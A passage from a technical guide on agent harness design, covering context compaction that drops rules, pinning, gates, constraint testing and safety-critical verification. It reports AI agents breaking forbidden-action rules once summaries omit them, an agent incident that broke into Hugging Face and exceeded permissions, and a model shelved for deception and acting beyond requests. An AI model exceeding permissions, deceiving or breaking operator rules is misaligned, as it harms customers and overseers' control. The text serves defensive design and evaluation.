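Code should also select the records where it can. A database query can use the customer's login to fetch that customer's bookings, while a model that writes its own search may word it differently each time. When no identifier is available, the harness has to search by text. Handa and Azad compared two fixed rules for this, searching with all the user's messages joined together and searching with only the latest message. Averaged over seven search methods, scores fell by 5.1 points with all the messages and 7.1 with the latest when the question was split across messages. BM25, which matches keywords,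 was the exception and did better with the latest message, so a team should test the rule with its own search software.

The customer's requests are harder to store because they arrive as free text. Having the customer fill in a form gives the most repeatable entries. If a model extracts the requests from the conversation instead, the list may vary between runs, but the agent can read it back to the customer before acting on it.

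The list should state complete instructions. Liu and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini either a summary of the conversation or facts from a memory store called Mem0. Average success rose from 53.6% to only 54.7% with the summary and 56.5% with Mem0, compared with 73.9% with the rewritten instruction. However, a model also does the rewriting, and even with it GPT-5.2 had mixed results on 37% of the instructions.

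Repeating the customer's words helps less. In tests by Laban and colleagues, GPT-4o averaged 59.1% when the instruction came in pieces. It reached 65.3% when each message repeated all the earlier ones, and 76.6% when a final message restated everything, still below the 93.0% it scored with a single complete message. A real harness can't detect in advance which message will be the last, but it can detect when the model proposes a cancellation. It could hold that call, show the model the complete request and let the model confirm or correct it. Laban and colleagues didn't test this. They tried warning the model that information might arrive in pieces, which raised scores by about 1%.

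None of these experiments compared a template with a growing context in an agent that runs tools. The template should reduce run-to-run variance because it removes some of the differences between contexts, but a team has to measure how much it does so. The template also creates a new risk, because any record it leaves out is missing from every run.

### Clearing, separating and storing

Tool results often take up much of a long context, and many are useful for only a step or two. The harness that Salle and colleagues used for coding agents could clear them by a fixed rule. It kept the latest exchange and up to 40,000 tokens of recent tool output. In older calls, it kept the tool's name and arguments but replaced the output with a short note saying it had been cleared, so the model could see which call to repeat if it needed the data again. To avoid constant small changes, the harness cleared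 old results only when this would free at least 20,000 tokens.

Clearing tool results doesn't require a model, so the same history always leaves the same text. Salle and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that clearing improved performance on an internal search test by 29%. In their own tests, clearing combined with summaries gave about the same task scores as summaries alone.

Separate contexts keep the details of a subtask out of the main context. For example, to compare 40 alternative flights, the harness could start a second agent with an empty context and pass only its answer back to the main agent. The second agent doesn't have the main agent's rules unless the harness copies them in. Its answer can vary between runs, so the harness should check it like any other tool result. Salle and colleagues mention this design as an alternative to summarizing, but leave testing it to future work.

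The harness can also keep information in variables or files and add it to the context only when the agent needs it. Salle and colleagues describe Recursive Language Models, a method that loads the whole input into a variable, which the model examines by writing code. They cite a test in which a GPT-5 agent that relied on summaries scored 70.5 on web research but 0.1 on a task whose answers depended on almost every line of the input.

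### How compaction removes rules

Many harnesses deal with a full context by compaction, which replaces older parts with a shorter summary. A language model usually writes the summary, so two runs with identical histories can get different summaries, and one may omit a rule that the other includes.

In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) tested agents in simulated sessions. In each one, the agent received a rule, did a long stretch of harmless work, and then got a request that the rule forbade. Five of the nine rules were company policies, such as not emailing anyone outside the company or not spending more than $100. The other four were general safety rules, such as not deleting a production database. Code checked the agent's tool call for the forbidden effect, such as an email to an outside address.

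The table shows how often each model broke the rules.

| Model | No rule given | Rule in full context | After compaction | After compaction, rule pinned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 37% | 0% | 59% | 0% |
| GLM-5.1 | 44% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 48% | 0% | 30% | 0% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 48% | 0% | 59% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33% | 0% | 19% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 56% | 0% | 41% | 0% |
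| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 63% | 0% | 4% | 0% |
| All seven | 47% | 0% | 30% | 0% |

For the last column, Chen used pinning, in which code puts chosen text back into the context unchanged after every compaction. Each pinned rule took about 47 tokens.

The experiment covered 1,323 sessions across seven conditions, but each model's percentage comes from only 27 sessions, three for each rule. Claude's 19% is five violations in 27, which is consistent with a true rate from 6% to 38%. Chen suggests that compaction can be worse than never stating the rule, because DeepSeek broke rules more often after compaction than without any rule, but with so few sessions that difference could be due to chance. Chance cannot explain the overall rise from 0% to 30%, and a larger test on five of the models found a rise of 37 points, with a 95% interval of 31 to 43.

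The violations seem to result from the missing rule rather than the length of the context. GLM-5.1 broke no rules in an uncompressed context of 5,900 tokens. It broke the rule in 60% of sessions when the summary left it out, and in none when Chen put the rule back into the same summary.

Chen also had three models write summaries for one another. Each figure below is the share of 15 sessions in which the agent broke the rule. These sessions used only the company policies.

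| Summary written by | DeepSeek as agent | GLM as agent | Claude as agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 93% | 53% | 33% |
| GLM | 13% | 7% | 7% |
| Claude | 60% | 53% | 47% |

GLM looked safe in the main experiment because it wrote summaries that kept the rules. With DeepSeek's summaries, it broke the rules about half the time. Chen concludes that it matters which model wrote the summary but not which model is the agent. However, the agent mattered too, since the violation rate with DeepSeek's summaries ranged from 33% to 93% depending on the agent.

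Compaction raised violations of the company policies by 50 points, but violations of the safety rules, which models often follow without being told, rose by only 6. An airline's refund limit is like the company policies, because a model has no basis for refusing a $600 refund unless the limit is in its context.

Chen's summaries were deliberately short. When the limit tightened from 300 words to 15, the share of summaries that kept the rule fell from 88% to 23%, and violations rose from 7% to 28%. Repeated compaction also increased violations, from 0% to 78% over four rounds in one test. Deleting the oldest messages led to violations in 38% of sessions, while a method that always kept the oldest message, which contained the rule, led to none.

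The rule's position in the context also mattered. The system message holds the developer's standing instructions, and many harnesses leave it untouched during compaction. Rules placed there did not decay. Violations rose by 50 points when the same rule came in a user's message, 45 when it came from a memory entry and 33 when it came from a tool result. Pinning gives these other rules the same protection, as long as someone can write them as explicit text.

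Pinned rules didn't make the agents too cautious. Across three models, agents completed 99% of permitted requests that resembled prohibited ones when the rule was pinned, against 90% when it was in an ordinary full context. Pinning also worked when the relevant rule appeared alongside 15 others. But a model can still ignore a pinned rule, because the rule is only text. There were no violations in 189 sessions, which puts the 95% upper limit on the true rate at about 1.6%, or somewhat higher because the same nine rules recur.

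### Why task scores hold steady while rules disappear

Salle and colleagues studied compaction in much longer runs, some lasting hours. The agents had to reproduce machine learning papers (PaperBench), rebuild existing programs from scratch (ProgramBench) or train small language models (PostTrainBench). The harness compacted the context at thresholds from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens.

Scores for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which can both read about a million tokens, barely changed with the compaction threshold, even though GPT-5.4 averaged 15 compactions per run at the lowest threshold and two at the highest. The older GPT-5.3-Codex, with a limit of 400,000 tokens, was more sensitive. Its PaperBench score was about 0.60 at thresholds of 260,000 tokens and above, but 0.38 at 160,000. Each setting had only two runs per task, and the PostTrainBench results varied too much to support a conclusion,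 so small effects could have gone unnoticed.

The summaries also left out some of ProgramBench's three rules against cheating: don't copy the original program, don't use the internet, and write an original implementation. The summary instructions explicitly said to include constraints that should persist, but the first summary omitted an average of 0.92 of the three rules, and the tenth omitted 1.93. Across all its summaries, Claude Opus 4.6 omitted an average of 0.51 rules and never all three, while GPT-5.4 omitted 1.76 and GPT-5.3-Codex omitted 2.73. Part of the rise over time may come from the mix of models, since the GPT models compacted most often and also omitted the most rules.

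After each compaction, these agents could recover most of what they needed for a good score by rereading their code and results from disk. The rules existed only in the context, and the score didn't depend on them.

Chen's results look much worse partly because every session ended with a forbidden request. If agents rarely break rules that they can still read, the chance of a violation after a compaction is roughly

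$$P(\text{violation}) \approx P(\text{dropped}) \times P(\text{occasion}) \times P(\text{breaks rule} \mid \text{dropped, occasion})$$

where an occasion is a moment at which breaking the rule would help with the task. In Chen's sessions, the probability of an occasion was 1. The next table compares 81 of those sessions with the ProgramBench runs in which the agent hadn't broken a rule before its first compaction. For ProgramBench, each case is one rule after one compaction.

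| | Chen | Salle and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Rule missing from the summary | 78% (63 of 81) | 79% (3,940 of 4,980) |
| Rule broken when missing | 40% | 0.6% |
| Rule broken when present | 0% | 0.3% |

Rules disappeared at almost the same rate in both studies, but the consequences were very different. The programming agents probably had little reason to cheat during most of a run. They may also have tended to avoid cheating even without the rules, as Chen's agents tended to follow the general safety rules even when those were missing.

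The difference between 0.6% and 0.3% could easily be due to chance, so Salle and colleagues don't claim that the missing rules caused violations. For Claude Opus 4.6, 10 of the 12 runs with a violation broke a rule before any compaction. Still, the low rates are not entirely reassuring, because they apply to one rule after one compaction, and these runs averaged about 28 compactions each.

Real users' instructions show a similar pattern. Salle and colleagues examined 269 instructions from 44 sessions between people and coding agents. The next summary lost 6% of the instructions that described a feature to build, 36% of those about how to work, such as pausing for review, and 37% of those about what to leave alone. An agent can often infer a missing feature from the unfinished code, but it can't infer from the code that it should have stopped and asked.

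### What it costs to cut too much

Cutting context more aggressively reduced task scores for some models but not others. At the 160,000-token threshold, GPT-5.4's PaperBench score fell from 0.59 to 0.43 when the harness removed the model's older reasoning before summarizing. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex showed no such loss. When the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the summaries to save money, GPT-5.4 again fell to 0.43, and GPT-5.3-Codex fell from 0.38 to 0.18. Claude Opus 4.6's score stayed within the margin of error, so testing on Opus alone would not have revealed these losses.

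In another version, the harness saved the whole context to a file before each compaction and gave the file's location in the summary, but this didn't help either. The agent could benefit from the saved information only if it opened the right file at the right time. Scores for the two models with million-token contexts stayed about the same, while GPT-5.3-Codex's score fell to about 0.24.

None of the methods clearly beat the default, in which the model doing the task summarizes its own work. The default is a reasonable starting point for task performance, as long as code protects the rules separately.

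### A procedure for managing the context

A team can begin by listing every kind of text that reaches the model and deciding what the harness should do with it.

| Text | Treatment | Airline example |
|---|---|---|
| Rule that code can decide | Enforce it with a gate and pin a copy, so that the agent can explain it | The 24-hour cancellation rule |
| Rule that needs judgment | Pin it word for word | Don't promise compensation for distress |
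| Customer's requests and choices | Store them as a list and write it into every context | Refund to the original card |
| Facts that may have changed | Look them up again before acting | Available seats |
| Old results that a tool can return again | Clear them and keep the tool's name and arguments | An earlier flight search |
| Results that no tool can return again | Save them in a file and keep its location in the context | A customer's uploaded document |
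| Reasons for earlier decisions | Keep them until tests show that removing them is safe | Why the agent ruled out a flight |

Pinned text needs an owner and a version number. Otherwise the harness will keep restoring a policy after the airline has changed it.

The team should then test whether the rules survive, using the same summarizing model and instructions as in production:

1. Take saved traces that are long enough to trigger compaction, and summarize each one several times from the same point. Compare the summaries to see which rules and requests are sometimes missing.
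2. After every compaction, have code check that the pinned text is in the context word for word. If it isn't, the harness should restore it before the next model call.
3. Continue each run with a request that the rule forbids, and separately with a similar request that it allows.
4. Repeat this with no rule, with the full context, after compaction, and after compaction with pinning. If the agent refuses the forbidden request even without the rule, choose another request, because this one can't reveal whether the rule survived.
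5. Repeat the test after several rounds of compaction, and again whenever the model, the summarizing instructions or the policy changes.
6. Report violations, average success on permitted requests and pass^k separately.

The more harm a violation could do, the more runs a team should test. If a team sees no violations in 27 independent runs, the true rate could still be as high as 10.5%. Bringing that limit below 1% takes about 300 runs without a violation. For a rule that important, a gate is better wherever code can make the decision, because it works even when the rule is missing from the context.

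## Choosing how tight the constraints should be

Every constraint has a drawback. A gate that blocks forbidden changes may also block valid ones, and a fixed procedure handles only the cases its developers thought of. How tight the constraints should be depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does, which varies by type of request.

### What flexibility buys

A flexible agent can handle a case that nobody foresaw. Suppose a storm closes an airport, and a passenger asks to fly to a nearby city and continue by train. A state machine for cancellations has no state for this request, but an agent that can search for flights may find a route.

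Flexible agents also recover from many technical faults. Rabanser and colleagues made tools fail at random 20% of the time. In a separate test, they renamed parts of the tools and changed the format of the data. Most of the 15 models they tested succeeded nearly as often as normal in both tests. By contrast, ordinary code that reads a field called `booked_at` stops working when someone renames the field. The tests covered only some of the changes that agents meet in practice.

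Letting the model decide how to process information can raise average success too. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* reports that Claude Opus 4.6's accuracy on BrowseComp, a test of web browsing, rose from 45.3% to 61.6% when the model could write code to filter its own tool results. This freedom doesn't require looser permissions, since the harness can still check each tool call.

Finally, a flexible agent can try several solutions. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds is

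$$1-(1-p)^k$$

If an agent succeeds on a task with probability $p = 0.5$, it has an 87.5% chance of succeeding at least once in three independent attempts. A fixed procedure that fails on the task will fail all three times. But repeated attempts help only if a person or a program can recognize the correct result and the failed attempts do no harm.

A model with complete freedom can also waste a lot of work. The programmer Armin Ronacher asked GPT-6 Astra to build a version of Python with new features and let it decide the whole workflow, including how to manage its context and when to start other agents. After 35 hours and about 4 billion tokens, it had produced "absolutely nothing of value". This was one project with an ambitious goal, but a spending limit or a check on intermediate results could have stopped it much earlier.

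### The same error on every run

Suppose an airline's agent wrongly refuses 5% of valid cancellations, at random. A passenger who asks again gets a new chance, so only 0.25% of passengers get two wrong refusals in a row.

The airline then moves the decision into code, but the code calculates the 24-hour window in the wrong time zone. This mistake also affects 5% of valid requests, but now the same passengers get a refusal every time they ask. Average success stays at 95%, and outcome consistency rises from 0.81 to 1.

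The coded error is easier to find and fix. If 40 of these passengers ask in a month, the original agent wrongly refuses about two of them, which could look like chance. The code refuses all 40, and correcting one line fixes the error for all such passengers.

On the other hand, a shared error can affect many people before anyone notices. If an agent has an independent 5% chance of wrongly refusing each of 1,000 valid requests, it refuses about 50, with a standard deviation of about seven. If instead each new version of a rule has a 5% chance of containing a bug that refuses everyone, the average over many versions is still 50, but any one version refuses either nobody or all 1,000 people. A team can limit this damage by applying a new rule to a small share of requests first.

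### When a gate pays for itself

A team can estimate whether a gate is worth having by comparing the violations it stops with the valid actions it blocks. Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 changes to records, 50 of which break policy. A gate stops 45 of those 50 and wrongly blocks 19 of the 950 valid changes. If a violation costs $V$ and a false block costs $F$, the gate pays for itself when

$$45V > 19F \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad \frac{V}{F} > \frac{19}{45} \approx 0.42$$

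The gate is therefore worthwhile even if a violation is only half as harmful as a false block. The baggage gate in the earlier audit made two correct rejections and 40 false blocks, so it would be worthwhile only if a violation were at least 20 times as harmful as a false block.

More generally, let $\pi$ be the share of proposed changes that break policy, $r$ the share of violations that the gate stops, and $f$ the share of valid changes that it blocks. The gate pays for itself when

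$$\frac{V}{F} > \frac{(1-\pi)f}{\pi r}$$

In the example, $\pi$ is 5%, $r$ is 90% and $f$ is 2%. The next table shows hypothetical better models that propose fewer violations, with the same $r$ and $f$. The last column is based on an assumed cost of $300 per violation and $10 in staff time per false block.

| Changes that break policy | Violations stopped per 1,000 changes | False blocks per 1,000 changes | Ratio needed | Net gain per 1,000 changes |
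|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 45 | 19 | 0.42 | $13,310 |
| 0.5% | 4.5 | 19.9 | 4.4 | $1,151 |
| 0.05% | 0.45 | 20 | 44 | −$65 |

The same gate goes from very profitable to slightly harmful because the model improves. The airline could then remove the gate or correct the rule to reduce false blocks. If a violation cost $3,000 instead of $300, the gate would still pay for itself in the last row.

The gate could also send flagged calls to a person. If a review costs $R$ and the reviewer always decides correctly, reviewing all 64 flagged calls costs $64R$, while blocking them all costs $19F$ in false blocks. Review is cheaper when $R$ is less than about 0.3 times $F$. Review makes sense when a false block would lose a customer, but not when it would only lead to a short phone call.

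An agent can sometimes find another valid way to finish the task after a false block, which lowers $F$. Measuring $r$ requires the sample of allowed calls from the gate audit described earlier.

### Strict output formats and reasoning

Constraining the form of a model's output can affect its reasoning. *Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024) compared free text with structured formats such as JSON, which stores information in named fields. In one question, Eliza earns $10 an hour for the first 40 hours and 1.2 times as much after that, and the model has to calculate her pay for 45 hours. GPT-3.5 Turbo answered correctly ($460) in free text but incorrectly in a structured format.

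One cause was the order of the fields. In a task that required joining the last letters of several words, GPT-3.5 Turbo put the answer before the reasoning in every response it gave in JSON mode, a setting that guarantees valid JSON. A model generates text in order, so the reasoning came too late to affect the answer.

The table shows results on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. A schema here is an instruction that names the fields the model must fill in.

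| Model | Correct in free text | Correct in JSON, no schema | Correct in JSON with schema | Unreadable JSON |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 89.3% | 89.7% | 89.2% | 0.03% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 86.5% | 87.0% | 23.4% | 60.1% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 76.0% | 74.7% | 49.3% | 0.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 75.1% | 64.7% | 48.9% | 22.8% |

The last column suggests that much of the loss for Claude and Llama came from malformed JSON rather than worse reasoning. Claude's correct and unreadable answers add up to 83.5%, close to its score in free text. Tam and colleagues argue, however, that unreadable output wasn't the main cause overall. On the letter-joining task, only 0.15% of Llama's JSON was unreadable, but its score was 38 points lower than in free text. Malformed output also can't explain GPT-3.5 Turbo's result.

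The losses were smaller with gpt-4o-mini and a newer method that forces the output to match a schema. Accuracy on the math problems was 94.6% in free text, 87.0% in JSON mode and 91.7% with the enforced schema. On the letter-joining task, accuracy was slightly higher with the enforced schema (86.1%) than in free text (83.1%).

On the math problems, the enforced schema also reduced the standard deviation between differently worded prompts from 4.0 to 0.7 points. On a task about tracking shuffled objects, the standard deviation rose slightly. These figures measure sensitivity to wording, which is different from run-to-run variance.

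Strict formats can help when the model only has to choose from a list. JSON mode clearly improved Gemini 1.5 Flash's accuracy in choosing among 49 possible diseases. Tam and colleagues suggest that limiting the possible answers prevents some mistakes. The airline's fixed list of reasons for cancelling limits the possible answers in a similar way.

Separating reasoning from formatting avoids most of the drop in scores. When models first answered in free text and then converted the answer to the required format, most scored about the same as with free text alone. A developer can also put a reasoning field before the answer field.

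These models all date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may lose less. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, developers can't turn off reasoning in GPT-6 Astra, which also supports enforced schemas. If the model reasons before it writes the structured answer, the order of the fields should matter less. A team can check by running the same tasks with and without the schema. It should also measure time, since a model may need several attempts to satisfy a strict format. In Dhage's experiment, for example, requiring a validated plan slowed Gemma-3-27B.

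### Whether stronger models still need constraints

Violation rates are falling, which weakens the case for some constraints. OpenAI built a test based on an incident in which its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The test gives a model a difficult or impossible task and measures how often it exceeds its permissions. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards in its released version, did so in 48% of cases, and GPT-6 Astra did so in none. Rabanser and colleagues also found that the most capable model from each of three developers followed the rules best.

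Stronger models can succeed with simpler harnesses. Prithvi Rajasekaran of Anthropic built a harness in which several agents created complete applications together. Rajasekaran, quoted in *The Latticework* (2026), argues that each part of a harness rests on an assumption about what the model can't do alone, and that these assumptions "can quickly go stale as models improve". The application harness divided the work into short planned stages called sprints. According to the blog post *Harness Design Moves, Not Shrinks*, Anthropic dropped the sprints with Claude Opus 4.6 because the model could stay coherent without them.

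Old rules can hinder a new model. OpenAI warns that GPT-6 Astra is more sensitive than earlier models to instructions in the files it reads, and that unclear or conflicting instructions may make it stop too early. OpenAI strongly recommends that developers check these files when they switch models. Its sample instructions tell the model to work independently unless an action is "clearly destructive or irreversible". *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (2026) adds that a harness tuned for one model often works less well with another, and can change which model does better in a comparison.

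However, Rabanser and colleagues found that consistency has improved much more slowly than average success. A model that rarely breaks a rule may still solve a task on one run and fail it on the next.

Harness improvements can also carry over from weak models to strong ones. Xu, Wen and Li (2026), in *Adapting the Interface, Not the Model*, developed a harness called Life-Harness, which has four layers:

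1. Before the run, it adds notes on the tools' rules and common mistakes to the context.
2. It finds advice from earlier runs that matches the task.
3. Before each action, code corrects obvious formatting errors and blocks actions that are certain to fail.
4. After each action, code looks for repetition or lack of progress and tells the model to change course.

GPT-5.5 wrote and revised these layers after reading failed runs by a small model, Qwen3-4B. A revision replaced the current harness only if it raised accuracy on the same set of training tasks. Xu and colleagues then froze the harness and tested it on new tasks in seven environments, including τ-bench's airline and retail settings and τ²-bench's telecom setting.

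With the harness, Qwen3-4B's average success rose from 31% to 64%. In the three customer service settings, where each task ran three times, average success rose from 36.3% to 71.0%, and the share of tasks solved in all three runs rose from 12.5% to 57.5%. The gap between these two measures shrank from 24 points to 13.5, which suggests that the harness also made the agent more consistent.

The same harness raised average success by 2.8 points for GPT 5.5, 4.4 for Claude Opus 4.8 and 3.4 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Scores rose in 18 of the 21 combinations of model and environment. These gains were smaller than Qwen3-4B's partly because stronger models have fewer errors left to remove. The harness also removed a smaller share of their errors, 12–19% compared with about 48% for Qwen3-4B.

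Some individual gains were still large. On retail tasks, success rose from 72.5% to 84.2% for Opus 4.8 and from 68.3% to 80.8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, while GPT 5.5 stayed at 72.5%. On airline tasks, GPT 5.5 rose only from 78.3% to 80.0%, which matches an increase from 47 to 48 successes in 60 runs.

A harness can also make an agent worse. Xu and colleagues used a competing method, Meta-Harness, to build a harness for Qwen3-4B from the same training tasks. That harness reduced the model's success rate on airline tasks from 35.0% to 11.7%.

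A new version of a model can also be less likely to stay within its instructions, as happened with GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI planned to release it in October 2026 but canceled after internal safety tests (CNA, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, 2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception (TheWrap, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*, 2026). It was also willing to do more than it was asked without checking back. Both tendencies were stronger than in previous models, according to Jackson's *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (2026).

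OpenAI's tests caught the problem before customers could use the model, so the case doesn't show that released models are getting worse. But GPT-6 Astra had scored 0% on OpenAI's test for exceeding its permissions. A company that removed its gates because of that score would have been relying on every later model to behave equally well. OpenAI itself monitors GPT-6 Astra for misaligned behavior while customers use it.

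Developers can resolve much of this disagreement by separating the company's rules from aids for the model. An airline's refund limit stays the same whichever model it uses, so a gate can enforce it for all of them. Dividing a programming job into sprints compensates for a model that loses track of long tasks, and a stronger model may not need it. Better models make such aids less useful, but they make a refund gate less useful only if violations become so rare or minor that they would do less harm than the gate's false blocks.

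### Matching the design to the work

Four properties of a task help to decide how tightly to constrain it.

A check belongs before an irreversible action, as Mandl and colleagues recommend, but it may belong after a change that is easy to undo.

How accurate the check must be depends on the cost of an error, as in the break-even calculation, and on whether a person sees the result before it takes effect. Rabanser and colleagues point out that an agent with a 90% success rate may be a useful assistant but unacceptable if it works alone and its failures are unpredictable.

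The more requests vary, the fewer steps code can set in advance. If nearly all requests follow the same few steps, a coded procedure works well. If many requests need a step nobody has planned, the model should choose the steps, and code should check the important actions.

The more changes an agent proposes, the more it is worth spending on controls. In the first row of the break-even table, the gate saves about $13 per proposed change. If it costs $20,000 to build and test, it pays for itself after about 1,500 changes. In the second row, where only 0.5% of changes break policy, the gate pays for itself after about 17,400 changes.

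The table applies these properties to an airline.

| Work | Reversible? | Cost of an error | Variety | Volume | Suitable design |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering questions about baggage | Usually | Low | High | High | Free loop with tools that can only read |
| Changing a seat | Yes, while the old seat is free | Low | Low | High | Coded procedure, with a model to interpret the request |
| Refunding a standard ticket | Often not | High | Low | High | Coded procedure that applies the refund policy |
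| Rebooking passengers after a storm | Only while seats are left | Medium | High | Irregular | Free loop, with a gate on every booking change |
| Compensating an unusual complaint | Often not | High | High | Low | The agent prepares the case and a person decides |

### Removing one constraint at a time

A team can test whether a constraint still helps by removing it and rerunning the same tasks. Xu and colleagues did this with each layer of Life-Harness, using Qwen3-4B. The table shows average success. The figures for versions with a layer removed are calculated from the relative losses they report. ALFWorld is a set of simulated household tasks.

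| Version | Airline | Telecom | ALFWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full harness | 60% | 90% | 88% |
| Without notes on tools and rules | 55% | 76% | 87% |
| Without advice from earlier runs | 55% | 74% | 87% |
| Without checks before actions | 23% | 81% | 87% |
| Without monitoring for lack of progress | 58% | 57% | 12% |
| No harness | 35% | 26% | 17% |

The most important layer differed between environments. Checks before actions mattered most for the airline tasks, while the household tasks depended almost entirely on monitoring for lack of progress. A team that tested only the airline tasks might have judged that monitoring nearly useless and removed it.

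The layers also depended on one another. Removing only the checks before actions made the agent do worse on airline tasks than it did with no harness at all. If two constraints overlap, such as two gates that block the same forbidden refund, removing either one changes nothing, but removing both lets the refund through. A team should therefore test the final combination before using it, in addition to testing each removal separately.

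The test can go like this:

1. List every constraint and the failure it should prevent.
2. Before removing one, write down which tasks should improve and which should get worse. *One Recipe, Many Harnesses* (2026) uses such predictions to judge automatic changes to a harness, and checks them in the next round of runs.
3. Remove the constraint in a test environment, where forbidden actions can do no real damage.
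4. Run the same tasks several times with and without it, including tasks that tempt the agent to do what the constraint prevents.
5. Compare average success, pass^k, violations, false blocks and cost separately.
6. Put the constraint back before removing the next one. After testing them all, remove those that didn't help and test the remaining set.

Repeated runs matter because most single constraints have small effects. *Harness Design Moves, Not Shrinks* tests the lessons stored in a coding agent's harness by comparing results over many sessions rather than judging each one. With more than 30 sessions a day at $1 to $5 each, the data accumulate quickly. For rare requests, the airline may need to create test cases instead of waiting for enough data.

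A harness also needs retesting when developers change it, even if the model stays the same. *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* cites audits of dozens of releases of human-maintained harnesses, in which changes often failed to improve the agent or made it worse at tasks it had previously handled.

A gate that has never rejected a call may still be worth keeping, because it could stop a rare but serious violation. If it rejects none of 3,000 independent calls by a new model, its true rejection rate is probably below 0.1%, so it makes very few false blocks. It also usually adds only milliseconds to each call. An unnecessary instruction is a better candidate for removal, because it takes up context in every run and may make the model stop when it should continue.

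A team that removes a constraint should keep the constraint's code and tests. If the next model fails those tests, the team can restore the constraint before customers use that model.

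## Justifying an agent in safety-critical work

When an agent wrongly cancels a booking, the airline can usually compensate the passenger, but a hospital can't undo a fatal dose of medicine. Before a hospital lets an agent draft medication orders, it needs good reason to believe that dangerous errors will be extremely rare. Test runs can only partly justify that belief, because rarer errors take far more runs to rule out.

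### What clean test runs can show

Let $p$ be the probability of a dangerous error in one run. The probability that $n$ independent runs all avoid it is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper limit on $p$ after $n$ clean runs, which the gate audit also used, is the value that makes this probability 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this formula to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication. The formula works well for more than about 30 cases.

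| Error rate to rule out | Clean runs needed | Errors at that rate, with 1,000 orders a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 10 a day |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 1 a day |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 1 every 100 days |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 1 every 2,700 years |

A single error during testing raises the limit to about $4.7/n$, so ruling out a 1% rate would take about 470 runs instead of 300. Accepting less confidence reduces the number of runs only a little. *CORE-RL* (2026), which tests controllers for simulated robots, needs about 45 clean runs to rule out a 5% failure rate with 90% confidence, and would need 59 with 95% confidence.

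The last row of the table uses the US aviation regulator's limit of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours, which Rabanser and colleagues cite. A thousand test systems running day and night would need about 340 years to complete three billion hours of testing. Butler and Finelli of NASA concluded in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that statistical testing can't establish such rates for any kind of software.

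Clean results also become weaker evidence as errors become rarer. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) compares each error rate with one twice as high. A set of 520 clean runs is about 14 times as likely at an error rate of 0.5% as at 1%, so it distinguishes well between the two. It is only 1.3 times as likely at 0.05% as at 0.1%.

All these figures assume that the runs are independent and resemble real use. Running the same ten medication requests 30 times each gives 300 runs but reveals little about an eleventh request. The limit also applies to a single run, while an agent in use may get many attempts. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) analyzes tests of whether an agent could complete a dangerous task with four stages. Suppose the agent fails all ten attempts at each stage. If every failure sends it back to the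 start, this record supports a 1% limit on its chance of completing the task in up to 169 attempts. If the agent keeps its progress after a failure, the same record supports that limit for only ten attempts. Both results assume that the agent is no more likely to succeed in real use than in the tests, which the tests can't confirm.

### A check small enough to verify

A hospital can get much stronger evidence about a small piece of deterministic code. Suppose a function rejects any order that would take a patient's daily total of a drug above 4,000 mg. Developers can test it with daily totals of 3,999, 4,000 and 4,001 mg, and they need to run each case only once because the function is deterministic. A pharmacist can read the rule, and a program verifier can prove that the function never accepts an order that would exceed the limit.

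Such a proof is practical only if engineers design the system for it. Johnson and Butler make this point in *Design for Validation* about life-critical systems, such as those in airliners, and recommend using few interacting parts. For an agent, this favors a short check outside the model over rules scattered through its prompts and tools.

Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, work out when a safety argument can rest on the gate alone, whatever model proposes the actions. Every action must pass through the gate, and there must be a separately verified fallback for rejected actions. The probability of a safety violation over $T$ steps is then at most

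$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\bar\alpha_t + \eta$$

where $\bar\alpha_t$ limits the probability that the gate would permit at least one dangerous action at step $t$, and $\eta$ is the remaining risk in the fallback and the design analysis. Nothing in the formula depends on the model, so a hospital could replace the model without redoing this part of the argument.

The words "at least one" matter because agents retry. Suppose a statistical check, such as a language model acting as a judge, has a 5% chance of accepting each dangerous proposal. If its errors are independent, an agent that tries ten different dangerous proposals has a 40% chance of getting at least one accepted, and with 50 proposals the chance is 92%. A fixed comparison adds no randomness of its own, but it can still produce the wrong decision if its data are wrong.

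### A simple controller that overrides a complex one

Engineers have long wanted to use controllers that are too complex to verify. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes early work on one solution, the Simplex architecture. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) lists its three parts: a high-performance controller that nobody fully trusts, a simple safe controller, and a monitor that selects which controller to use.

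*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) illustrates the idea with two programs that sort a list. One is fast but may contain bugs, and the other is slow but proven correct. The fast program can only rearrange the items, so it can't add, change or delete any. When it finishes, code checks that the items are in order. If they aren't, or if time runs out, the slow program sorts the list, so the result is always correct, whatever bugs the fast program has.

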